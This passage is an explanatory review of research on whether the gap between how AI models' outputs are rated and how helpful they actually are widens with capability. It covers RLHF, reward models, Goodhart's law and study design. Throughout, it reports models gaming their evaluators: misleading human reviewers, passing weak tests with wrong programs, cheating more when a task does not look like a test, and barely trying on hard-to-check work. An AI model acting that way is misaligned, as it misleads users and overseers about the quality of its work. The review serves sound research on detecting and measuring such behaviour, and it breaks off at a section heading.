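# Whether the gap between rated and actual helpfulness widens as AI models become more capable

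## Rated helpfulness, actual helpfulness and model capability

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions, write programs and carry out longer tasks for users. Their developers cannot tell from an answer alone how much it helped, so they rely on an evaluator to rate it. The evaluator may be a person, a second AI model or a set of automatic tests. Evaluators make mistakes, and developers train the next model on the evaluators' ratings, including the mistaken ones. Researchers disagree about whether the gap between how good answers look and how good they are will grow or shrink as models become more capable.

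A reviewer who tries a program on two simple inputs may approve it because both outputs are correct, even though the program fails on almost every other input. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) built a training run around this situation in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Their programming problems came with about 34 tests each, but they had found in a pilot study that people who check such programs write only two or three simple tests. So they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, and used the full set to check whether the programs worked.

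The reviewer's verdict is the program's *rated helpfulness*, which is how good an evaluator says an output is. *Actual helpfulness* is how well the output does what the user needs, according to a better check than the evaluator had, in this case the full set of tests. If approval counts as 1 and rejection as 0, and a program scores 1 for passing all 34 tests and 0 otherwise, the approved program has a rated helpfulness of 1 and an actual helpfulness of 0. *The gap* is rated helpfulness minus actual helpfulness, for the same outputs and on the same scale, so here it is 1. Over many outputs the gap is an average, so if 55 of 100 programs work and the reviewer approves 70, it is 15 percentage points. The gap can be negative if a harsh reviewer rejects good programs.

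Any figure for actual helpfulness is only as reliable as the check used to produce it. Even the better check can be wrong, since 34 tests can still miss a bug. The check may be a known answer for a mathematics problem, or the firm's profits a year later for business advice. It is hard to say what the check would be for a poem.

### How ratings enter training

Developers use ratings to choose between finished models. Wen and colleagues give the example of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, read answers from two models and pick the one they prefer. Companies use such votes to evaluate and advertise their models. Developers also use ratings to train models, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

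In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to tasks for which a good reward is hard to write down, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. Having a person score every attempt was impractical, because such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. Instead, contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A second neural network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the robot's reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the robot's behaviour.

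An early experiment showed the weakness of training on human judgments. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a robot hand that was trained to grasp objects while people judged it through a single camera. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be holding it. The researchers then added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to language models at OpenAI. About 40 contractors first wrote sample answers, and the team tuned the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same request. From the rankings the team trained a *reward model*, which takes a request and an answer and returns a single number. The number has a meaning in terms of preference. If answer A scores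 r_A and answer B scores r_B, the reward model's prediction is that a person would prefer A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

Two responses with equal scores have the same predicted chance of being chosen. A response that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the contractors' choices as closely as possible.

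In the last step, the reward model replaces the contractors and scores the answers. The *policy*, the model that writes the answers, responds to new requests, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, because a reward model is least reliable on answers unlike the ones people ranked.

Errors can enter this chain in two places. First, the contractors may misjudge an answer. They did not write the requests, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor may read a request differently from how the user meant it. Two contractors comparing the same pair of answers agreed about 73% of the time. Second, the reward model may mispredict the contractors' judgments, and the policy is then trained on preferences they don't have.

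Researchers call the score that training optimizes the *proxy reward*, and the score that represents what people actually want the *gold reward*. Gold rewards are expensive to collect from human raters, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used the scores of one large reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its labels to serve as proxies. The proxy score minus the gold score then simulates the gap between rated and actual helpfulness. This gap can be measured exactly because the large model's scores are defined as correct, but for the same reason the experiment doesn't show how far real people would agree with them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines its "proxy gap" the other way round, as the true objective minus the proxy, so an overrated answer has a negative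 gap.

### Tests and AI judges in the rater's place

In mathematics and programming, a computer can do much of the rating. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a Chinese reasoning model by comparing its final answers to mathematics problems with the known answers and running its programs against prepared test cases. The training used no reward models for these tasks, because models in training had learned to exploit them during long runs. This failure is known as reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a flaw in the scoring instead of by doing the task. For ordinary requests, the training used a reward model of helpfulness, based on comparisons made by another language model. That model judged each pair of answers four times, with the order shuffled, and the 66,000 pairs that showed a clear preference were kept.

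Newer training runs mix these evaluators. Xiaomi trained *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) using test suites for coding tasks and checklists of yes-or-no items for office-type tasks. Code decided some of the items, and an earlier version of the model being trained decided the others. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a language model scores a research report from 0 to 4 on one criterion at a time. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), the model being trained never sees the tests that grade the requested behaviour. It earns partial credit for each check it passes, but loses the whole reward if it breaks something that used to work.

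A confident tone can mislead a person but not a test suite. However, a test suite checks only what its inputs cover, which is how the program in the opening example passed. The Xiaomi engineers acknowledge that their tests may miss required behaviour and may also reject valid solutions. Wang and colleagues accordingly treat human raters, AI judges and test suites alike, as evaluators whose scores capture only part of what people care about. That seems the right level of generality for asking about trends, although these evaluators make different kinds of errors, which may not change in the same way.

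### The two opposed claims

The strong form of the worry is that a more capable policy, trained against the same evaluator, will exploit the evaluator's errors more effectively and so widen the gap. Wang and colleagues offer a mechanism. Every evaluator gives the same score to some outputs that differ in ways that matter, so a sound proof and a fabricated argument may score equally. Training pushes the policy towards whichever is easier to produce, and a more capable policy can find more of these easy substitutes. This is a version of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

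Wen and colleagues add that people give more capable models more complex tasks, in which errors are harder to see at a glance. This fits Ryan Greenblatt's impression, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, that the recent systems he has used seem to barely try on tasks that are very hard to check, such as conceptual writing. That is one practitioner's experience, but evidence for the strong claim should appear first on tasks like these.

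The opposite argument is that evaluators overrate work when they miss its flaws, and a more capable model leaves fewer flaws to miss. A correct program, for example, passes whether it is given two tests or thirty-four. Evaluators also get better tools. At Xiaomi, a coding agent attempted each task four times, and an auditing agent then read the attempts, tests and logs and judged for itself which solutions were correct. A solution that passed the tests but that the auditor judged wrong pointed to a hole in the tests. Wen and colleagues list other aids that researchers have proposed for human raters, including critiques written by AI models, automatically generated test cases and debates between models.

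Optimists can also point to alignment, the broader question of whether AI systems do what their developers and users intend. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026) argues that models have become more aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, including compliance with a written specification of their behaviour. It adds that this improvement falls short of what the higher stakes require. Jan Leike, in *Alignment is not solved*, thinks the problem increasingly looks solvable. Both claims bear only indirectly on the gap between rated and actual helpfulness, because a model can follow its specification better on average while users still overrate the answers it gets wrong.

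The two claims contradict each other less than they seem to. The strong claim is about a fixed evaluator, and the opposite claim is about one that improves. They also tend to be about different tasks. On a fixed list of problems, a better model makes fewer mistakes, and once it makes none, a pass-or-fail evaluator can no longer overrate it. But if users bring harder problems as fast as models improve, the number of mistakes may not fall. The gap could narrow on short programs with thorough tests while widening on research summaries that nobody has time to check.

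### The size of the gap and its trend

The size of the gap and whether it grows with capability are separate questions, though people often use evidence about the first to answer the second. Suppose an evaluator approves 50% of a weak model's answers when 40% are right, and 90% of a strong model's answers when 80% are right. The gap is ten points for both models, so it does not grow with capability. A study that finds a large gap in a single model therefore gives little support to the claim that the gap widens. Testing that claim requires at least two models of different capability, judged by the same evaluator on the same tasks, or an account of how the evaluator and tasks changed. It also requires choosing a measure, because the difference in percentage points and the share of wrong answers approved can move in opposite directions.

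The harm from overrating may not fall as the gap shrinks, because models may be used for higher-stakes work. Five points of overrating in a system that runs a company's accounts may do more harm than twenty points in one that suggests recipes.

### What "more capable" stands for

Capability is how hard a task a model can do at its best. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they use proxies. Parameter count, the number of adjustable values in the model, suits controlled experiments because a laboratory can train models of several sizes in the same way. Gao and colleagues, for example, compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. A benchmark score, the result on a fixed set of tasks, comes closer to measuring capability itself. Release date is the easiest proxy to find for commercial models.

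A model's size does not always track its benchmark scores or how people rate its answers. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Benchmark scores can also rise while size stays constant. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a precursor of DeepSeek-R1, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 model with 310 billion parameters rose from 48.7 to 65.7 on the coding benchmark DeepSWE during reinforcement learning, and the version with about one trillion parameters rose from 58.4 to 72.6. The smaller model finished with a higher score than the larger one had at the start, so which of the two counts as "more capable" depends on when in training each is measured.

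A trend across release dates can be real without showing what caused it, because newer models differ from older ones in several ways at once. A model from 2026 may be larger than one from 2024, but it has also had different data and training, and its developers may have fixed the tests that its predecessor exploited.

Reinforcement learning makes it hard to tell whether capability itself widens the gap. The gains on AIME and DeepSWE came from training against an evaluator's score, so the models' capability rose together with the *optimization pressure* on them, meaning how far training had pushed each policy towards a high proxy reward. If such a model has a wider gap after training, either could be the cause. Benchmark scores also come from an evaluator, usually a test suite, so a model that has learned to exploit weak tests will look more capable on any benchmark whose tests are weak in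 the same way.

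## What would show the gap widening or narrowing

Studies of AI models measure the gap in four ways, which can disagree about the same data.

*Approval minus correctness* is the gap when raters give pass-or-fail verdicts, and it measures how much a scoreboard overstates a model's performance. The *false approval rate* is the share of wrong answers that raters approve, so it measures how well they catch mistakes. Wen and colleagues call it the false positive rate, while *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead reports the share of wrong answers that an evaluator rejects. The *share of approved answers that are wrong* is the chance that an answer that passed review is wrong. *Proxy score minus gold score* measures the gap when evaluators return a number instead of a verdict.

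Suppose two models each give 200 answers to the same raters.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 120 | 160 |
| Right answers that raters approve | 108 | 144 |
| Wrong answers | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong answers that raters approve | 32 | 24 |
| Approval minus correctness | 70% − 60% = 10 points | 84% − 80% = 4 points |
| Share of approved answers that are wrong | 32 of 140, about 23% | 24 of 168, about 14% |
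| False approval rate | 32 of 80, or 40% | 24 of 40, or 60% |

Model B makes half as many mistakes as model A, but its mistakes are harder to spot. Raters miss 60% of them, compared with 40% of model A's. Even so, the gap between approval and correctness is smaller for model B, and its approved answers are more reliable.

To see how this happens, let c be the share of answers that are right, f the false approval rate, and m the share of right answers that raters wrongly reject. Then

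approval minus correctness = (1 − c) × f − c × m.

The gap is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.10 for model A and 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.04 for model B. As a model becomes more accurate, 1 − c shrinks, which pulls the gap down even if f rises. Model B's gap would match model A's only if f reached 90%. Even if raters approved all 40 of model B's wrong answers, only 22% of its approved answers would be wrong, which is below model A's share.

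Wrongful rejections also cancel out wrongful approvals in the formula. If raters judge 100 answers, approving 20 bad ones and rejecting 20 good ones, the gap is zero even though they misjudged 40.

### Users and overseers

For a user who acts on approved answers, the relevant measure is the share of those answers that are wrong, and model B does better on it. An overseer who must catch errors, such as an engineer who reviews code for a bank, needs the false approval rate. For ordinary mistakes the overseer is also better off with model B, since 24 get through instead of 32. But the false approval rate matters a great deal if the number of mistakes rises or if a single missed error would be very harmful.

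Suppose model B moves to harder work and gets only 120 of 200 answers right, while the raters judge as well as before. They approve 108 right answers and 48 wrong ones. The gap is 18 points and 31% of approved answers are wrong, both worse than for model A. Of the three measures, only the false approval rate gave advance warning of this.

An overseer can't solve the problem just by rejecting more answers. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), an account of automatic checks on an educational AI product, reports that once real failures become rare, even a 1% false-alarm rate produces many more false alarms than real failures. If 20 answers in 10,000 are bad, a checker that catches all 20 and wrongly flags 1% of the others raises about 120 flags, about 100 of them false. The paper calls these false alarms "false positives", a term Wen and colleagues use to mean nearly the opposite.

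The false approval rate is also hard to estimate for a good model, because the model gives few wrong answers. In the example, the rise from 40% to 60% is only about twice its standard error, so a careful researcher would want more data before relying on it.

### Scores without a natural zero

Reward model scores need more preparation before one can be subtracted from another. Adding five points to every score leaves a reward model's predictions unchanged, so the zero is arbitrary. Gao and colleagues therefore shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and rescaled the proxy scores to fit the gold model's preferences. The difference then shows how much overrating the optimization has added, but not how much there was at the start. Scale is also a problem when comparing experiments. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, an ICLR Blogposts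 re-examination of Wen and colleagues' work, warns that each reward model has its own scale, so rewards can't be compared directly across conditions.

Test suites avoid this difficulty because a pass rate always runs from 0 to 100%. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a coding agent's pass rate on hidden tests from its pass rate on the tests it can see. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them.

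### Widening, narrowing and neither

If capability itself widens the gap, approval minus correctness should rise with capability among models that are trained equally hard against the same evaluator and tested on tasks they get wrong equally often. Equal error rates remove the disagreement in the worked example. If every model is wrong on 40% of its tasks, and raters wrongly reject the same share of right answers, the three measures of approval rise and fall together. A level or falling gap across a wide range of models would contradict the claim for that evaluator and that kind of task.

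If the gap is narrowing, both approval minus correctness and the false approval rate should fall on tasks as hard as the ones people actually bring. The claim of a narrowing gap fails if the improvement disappears on harder tasks. If the gap shrinks only because wrong answers are rarer, that doesn't show that evaluators are catching more errors. A more modest claim is that the gap narrows as long as evaluators improve too. Evidence against this would be a gap that closes when a better evaluator is introduced and reopens after developers train a model against that evaluator.

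Several common findings don't show that the gap is widening or narrowing as models become more capable. A large gap in one model doesn't show a trend, and a gap that grows during one model's training shows an effect of training. Higher approval may reflect better answers. When the measures diverge, as they do for models A and B, a researcher should report that mistakes have become rarer but harder to catch.

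A null result also needs care, because a small study can miss a real difference. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) compared training on weak tests with training on stricter ones, and decided before training that a loss of less than 1.5 percentage points on unseen tasks would count as no worse. The measured loss was 0.20 points, with an upper bound of 0.75.

### Other explanations for a trend

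The amount of training often differs between small and large models. Suppose a comparison finds:

- Small model after 500 training steps: a gap of 3 points.
- Large model after 5,000 training steps: a gap of 12 points.

The small model might also have reached 12 points with more training. Stopping both models early doesn't resolve this uncertainty. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), hacking appeared only after a certain point in training, which varied widely between runs.

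Models can also have the same capability and the same amount of training but differ in the *kind* of post-training, the training that follows a model's initial learning from text. Suppose a laboratory trains two copies of one model:

- Copy trained on coding tasks with sound tests: cheats on 1% of new tasks.
- Copy trained on coding tasks with weak tests: cheats on 30%.

Real differences can be larger than this. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), one model cheated on 0.5% of a set of impossible coding tasks after ordinary coding training, and on 52% after training that rewarded cheating. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) compared two DeepSeek models with the same pretraining and found exploit rates of 0.6% and 13.9%. Fine-tuning data in *Countdown-Code* (2026) strongly affected later reinforcement learning even though only 1.2% of the examples showed reward hacking.

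Stronger models may also outgrow a fixed set of tasks. Suppose an old and a new model show these gaps:

- On a benchmark from 2024: 8 points for the old model, 1 for the new one.
- On the problems people now bring to each model: 8 points for the old model, 12 for the new one.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) found that reward hacking fell over successive Anthropic reasoning models on a fixed set of programming problems, but they could not rule out that it had moved to harder tasks. If it had, the benchmark alone would wrongly suggest that the problem was going away.

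Even with suitable tasks, a scale may have no room left to show a difference. Suppose raters are far too generous to two models:

- Weaker model: 98% approval, 70% correctness, a gap of 28 points.
- Stronger model: 99% approval, 85% correctness, a gap of 14 points.

The gap can never be larger than the share of wrong answers, so the stronger model's gap could not have exceeded 15 points. The raters approve nearly everything from both models, so the gap narrows only because the stronger model's answers are better. Every model also scores close to the maximum on Zhao and colleagues' visible tests, so differences in the gap there come from the hidden tests.

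Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, note that a benchmark can stop distinguishing strong models even when their scores are well below perfect. One study they review found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. Easy tasks can also hide differences in cheating, since two models may both cheat on 0% of them but differ on difficult ones. Thaman found that models with near-zero exploit rates had higher rates on harder variants.

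Evaluators also change as models do. Suppose a survey compares two years:

- 2024 model, judged by 2024 raters: a gap of 10 points.
- 2026 model, judged by 2026 raters who use AI critiques: a gap of 10 points.

The gap may have stayed level because the newer model is harder to judge but raters have become better at judging. The 2024 raters might have produced a gap of 18 points for the newer model. Researchers can test whether models are getting harder to judge by keeping the evaluator fixed, but they need to let it improve to see whether users are better off. Changing the evaluator can also change the model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a cycle in which developers repair an evaluator and the model then adapts to the repair, so it may exploit another flaw or do so in ways that are harder to see.

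Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Suppose the same tasks appear in two settings:

- In a folder laid out like a coding exam: the model cheats on 1% of tasks.
- In a folder laid out like a company's own project: it cheats on 9%.

If more capable models recognise tests more reliably, the gap will appear to narrow in exam-like studies even if it is growing in ordinary use. Thaman's instructions to the models don't mention evaluation or monitoring. That removes the most obvious cue, but the tasks may still look like a test.

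### A study that would separate them

A decisive study would start with at least four sizes of one model family, built on the same architecture and data. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a suitable range, running the same reward designs on models from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters. The starting models should have had no reinforcement learning. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) used two small models from late 2024, before reinforcement learning on checkable answers became routine, because earlier training of that kind could interact with the hacking under study or mask it. A second family would show whether the result depended on one developer's methods.

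Every size would then receive several amounts of training, including none. Equal numbers of training steps do not ensure equal optimization pressure. Gao and colleagues' larger policy moved less far from its starting point than the smaller one in the same number of steps, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities a policy gives to answers before and after training. But KL divergence is unsuitable for comparing different training methods, because reinforcement learning moves a policy much further than simple selection does for a similar gain in proxy score. The safest course is to match runs by steps, by KL divergence and by gain in proxy score, and to check whether the conclusion holds in each case.

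Best-of-n sampling is a useful cross-check because it can apply the same optimization pressure, measured by KL divergence, to small and large policies. The policy writes n answers, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The KL divergence between the selected answers and the policy's usual answers is log n − (n − 1)/n, which depends only on n. Picking the best of 100 answers gives about 3.6 nats for a policy of any size.

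Each model needs its own tasks, chosen so that it gets about 40% of them wrong before training. Zhou and colleagues estimated success rates from 64 attempts by each model at each problem, which would work here. The study should take its measurements from fresh attempts rather than those used to choose the tasks, because a model that failed a problem by bad luck will tend to do better the next time.

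Matching gives the larger model harder tasks, which people may find difficult to check whichever model answers them. All the models should therefore also answer one common set of tasks. On that set, the researchers could calculate false approval rates only on questions that every model got wrong, as Wen and colleagues did with their two models, so that raters judge different wrong answers to the same questions.

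The same evaluator should judge every model, with the same time limit and without knowing which model wrote an answer. A stronger evaluator, such as raters with more time or a larger test suite, would then check the same outputs. This would show how many errors the stronger evaluator catches, but not how models would adapt to it, so a second group of training runs should use it from the start. Zhang's experiment is a good template. Two groups of runs used the same model, tasks, random seeds and computing budget, and differed only in whether the reward came from about three tests per task or about a hundred.

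The independent check must stay out of training, as the true reward did in *Countdown-Code*. The check itself also needs auditing. Zhang audited 2,821 programs that passed the weak tests but failed the stricter ones, and found that only about 48% were actually wrong. Gabor and colleagues found that some honest solutions failed hidden tests and some shortcuts passed them. Researchers should also confirm that the policy and the evaluator receive the whole task. The re-examination of Wen and colleagues' experiment found that the training code had cut many reading passages so short that the answer was missing.

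The size of the study depends on how many wrong answers the models give. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false approval rate from 40% to 50%, at the usual 5% significance threshold, a study needs about 385 wrong answers per model. A model that is right 95% of the time would have to give about 7,700 answers to produce that many. On matched tasks, where the model is right about 60% of the time, about 960 answers would be enough. Each task should have an exam-like version and one that resembles ordinary work, and the researchers should publish their margins and analysis before training starts.

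If the gap grew with model size at every level of training, on matched tasks and under the fixed evaluator, that would be strong evidence that capability widens it. If it grew with training but not with size, optimization pressure would be the better explanation. Size might also matter only after long training, so the study needs to test every combination of size and training. The untrained models help to interpret any increase. Zhang found that untrained models already produced the same wrong programs that the weak tests later rewarded, which suggests that training selected existing errors rather than teaching new ones.

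Even a complete study of this kind might not apply to models larger than those it tested. Zhang's models had between 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, and Zhang makes no claim beyond that scale. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their trends might break down for models that could. If the gap stayed constant up to 32 billion parameters, that would therefore be weak evidence about a much larger model that could work out how its evaluator operates.

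## Why theory allows either direction

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about the problems of managing British monetary policy. The adage does not specify how quickly a measure becomes unreliable, whether the true goal suffers, or whether the skill of the person or system being measured matters. Mathematical versions specify how quickly and how badly a measure fails under stated conditions, but hardly any include a term for capability.

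### Selecting on a noisy score

In the simplest version, the proxy reward of an answer is its true value plus random noise that has nothing to do with that value. An answer with a high score is then usually better than average and usually lucky as well. Gao and colleagues worked out how much of the score to credit to each. If X is the true value and Z is the noise, then

expected true gain = proxy gain × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)),

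where Var is the variance, a measure of spread, and a gain is the distance above the average answer. Suppose Var(Z) is one third of Var(X), so that the fraction is 3/4. Answers that score 4 above average on the proxy are then 3 better on average, which makes the gap 1. Answers that score 8 above average are 6 better, which makes the gap 2. The gap doubles while true value keeps rising. A user would be right to pick the higher-scoring answer, but would overestimate it by more.

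The formula is exact if X and Z are independent and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). It is approximately right if X is normal and the noise Z, whatever its shape, stays within a narrow band around its average. If this were the only effect, gold reward would always rise with proxy reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments it rose and then fell, so either the noise did not meet these conditions or another effect was also present.

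Capability doesn't appear in the formula. The gains of 4 and 8 come from different amounts of selection. If Var(X) is 3 and Var(Z) is 1, about one answer in 44 scores at least 4 above average, and about one in 32,000 scores at least 8 above. A more capable policy could raise or lower the variances. If nearly all its answers are good, Var(X) might fall from 3 to 1, and a proxy gain of 4 would leave a gap of 2. If it tries a wider range of approaches and Var(X) rises to 9, the gap at the same proxy gain is only 0.4.

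### When true value falls

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. Optimization pushes a policy towards answers unlike those the reward model learned from, where the relationship between score and quality is weaker. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model will keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example in which a policy has three possible answers to a request. Each answer has an acceptability, which is the probability that it is really acceptable, and a spurious score for some feature that raters reward but that doesn't make the answer acceptable. The reward is 60% acceptability and 40% spurious score.

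| | Chance before training | Acceptability | Spurious score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Answer B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Answer C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before training, the reward looks sensible because it ranks A above B and the policy rarely produces C. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(reward/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1, where λ is the strength of the KL penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. As λ approaches zero, the probability of C approaches 1 and average acceptability drops from 0.743 to 0.4. Gans reports only these end points, but the same formula gives the values between them.

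| Penalty λ | Chance of answer C | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.03 | 7% | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Light optimization helps, because it moves the policy from B to A. After that, the last 0.02 of reward costs 0.46 of acceptability.

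A more capable policy could do better or worse than this one. A weak policy that could never produce C would end at A, with an acceptability of 0.9, so the ability to find C makes the outcome worse. But a stronger policy might also find an answer D with an acceptability of 0.95 and a spurious score of 0.3. The reward for D would be 0.69, the highest of the four, so even unlimited optimization would end at an acceptability of 0.95. The effect of extra capability depends on whether it lets the policy find better honest answers or higher-scoring exploits.

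### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when an improvement on the proxy could make the true outcome worse. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. One of their examples is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning just the other two rooms scores 0, but their true values are 1 and 2. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists.

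Safe proxies of this kind are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a policy may choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step. But if the policies come from a finite list, and at least two of them behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

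*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this definition "clearly too restrictive" and proposes one based on correlation with the true reward instead. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition also counts harmless reversals. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward counts as hackable if some policy would solve climate change while leaving the dishes dirty, even though the robot is very unlikely to come across that policy. They also note that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

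Capability matters here because it affects which policies a model can carry out. Suppose a robot can clean at most one room and never acts at random. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is then unhackable, because no other room is worth more than the attic. If the robot can clean two rooms, the same proxy becomes hackable, because it ranks the attic above the bedroom and kitchen, which are worth more together. Adding policies can create a reversal like this but can't remove one, so if a stronger model can do everything a weaker one can and more, its proxy is at least as likely to be hackable. But we can't infer from a reversal's existence whether training will find it or how large the gap will be.

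### Rare, enormous errors

The result of heavy optimization also depends on how often an evaluator makes enormous errors. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as with financial returns. The normal distribution is light-tailed.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the starting policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy in KL divergence. Such a policy answers as before almost every time and very occasionally produces an output with a huge score. For example, if the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, one output in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that raises this to one in a thousand adds more than 1 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.013 nats. Picking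 the better of two answers gives a KL divergence of 0.19 nats. If the chance of a reward above t were e^(−t) instead, a policy that scored above 1,000 once in a thousand outputs would have a KL divergence of about 1 nat.

If errors cause the heavy tail and true value is light-tailed, this policy is no more helpful than the starting policy. The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent of true value. However, it shows only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed penalty is more likely to move the policy far from its starting point.

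They also studied a simpler form of optimization, which keeps only outputs whose score passes a threshold and then raises the threshold, assuming that error and true value are independent. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than true value, the average true value of the surviving outputs returns to its starting level as the threshold rises. It doesn't drop below that level, because with independent errors a better output always has at least as good a chance of passing. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, average true value grows without bound. This second result doesn't cover tasks that an answer either solves or fails, because their true value can't exceed 1.

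Light tails are not enough if errors depend on true value. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, true value is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator scores outputs exactly if they are more than 1 from the average, and makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on the rest. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but very high scores come almost entirely from ordinary outputs with large positive errors, so average true value stops growing as scores rise. Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, but the calculation gives 1, because the ordinary outputs that reach extreme scores are mostly those with true values close to 1 above the average. Their conclusion that the guarantee fails still holds.

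Dependence between the true goal and the error in the measure can also make optimization harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. They prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the error. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the goal and the error are independent. In one of its cases, the goal follows an exponential distribution and the error is heavy-tailed in a way that depends on the goal. Optimizing the measure then drives the goal's expected value from its starting average down to zero, the lowest value possible.

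Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found mostly light tails. The larger model's scores for 16,000 answers from a chat model were approximately normal. The researchers could not search every possible output, so they may have missed rarer extreme scores. But if reward errors are usually light-tailed, the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues observed needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think the errors in those experiments depended on true value.

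These theorems all describe a given starting policy under increasing optimization pressure. Drawing a conclusion about capability from them requires knowing how the evaluator's errors change when a stronger model writes the answers. Those answers might contain fewer flaws for the evaluator to miss, or they might contain more persuasive flaws.

### The cost of exploits and of honest work

A model may also exploit its evaluator because exploring a loophole takes less effort than exploring the solution, as Wang and colleagues argue from an experiment in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025). They varied how hard a loophole was to use, from a direct hint in the prompt to hints that required up to three steps to follow. With the direct hint, the model reached near-maximum reward within a few training steps. Each extra step in the hint slowed it down, but reward came close to the maximum in every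 version. Similarly, exploit rates rose on Thaman's harder tasks, which needed more honest work but offered the same exploits.

Capability lowers both costs. Suppose a model takes whichever route needs fewer steps:

| | Honest solution | Exploit | Shorter route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, old task | 30 steps | 20 steps | Exploit |
| New model, old task | 8 steps | 12 steps | Honest solution |
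| New model, harder task | 32 steps | 12 steps | Exploit |

The new model stops cheating on the old task because it can now do the work honestly with much less effort. On the harder task it cheats again, because only the honest solution takes more work. For instance, a program that recognises the visible test inputs may take about as long to write for a difficult problem as for an easy one. The gap can therefore narrow on a fixed benchmark but widen in use if people bring harder tasks as models improve.

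Cheating could also return on the old task if the new model needed only 5 steps for the exploit. A model too weak for either route would fail. The account also assumes that both routes earn the same reward and that nobody penalises the exploit, so improved detection can make honest work the better choice even when it takes longer.

### From optimization pressure to capability

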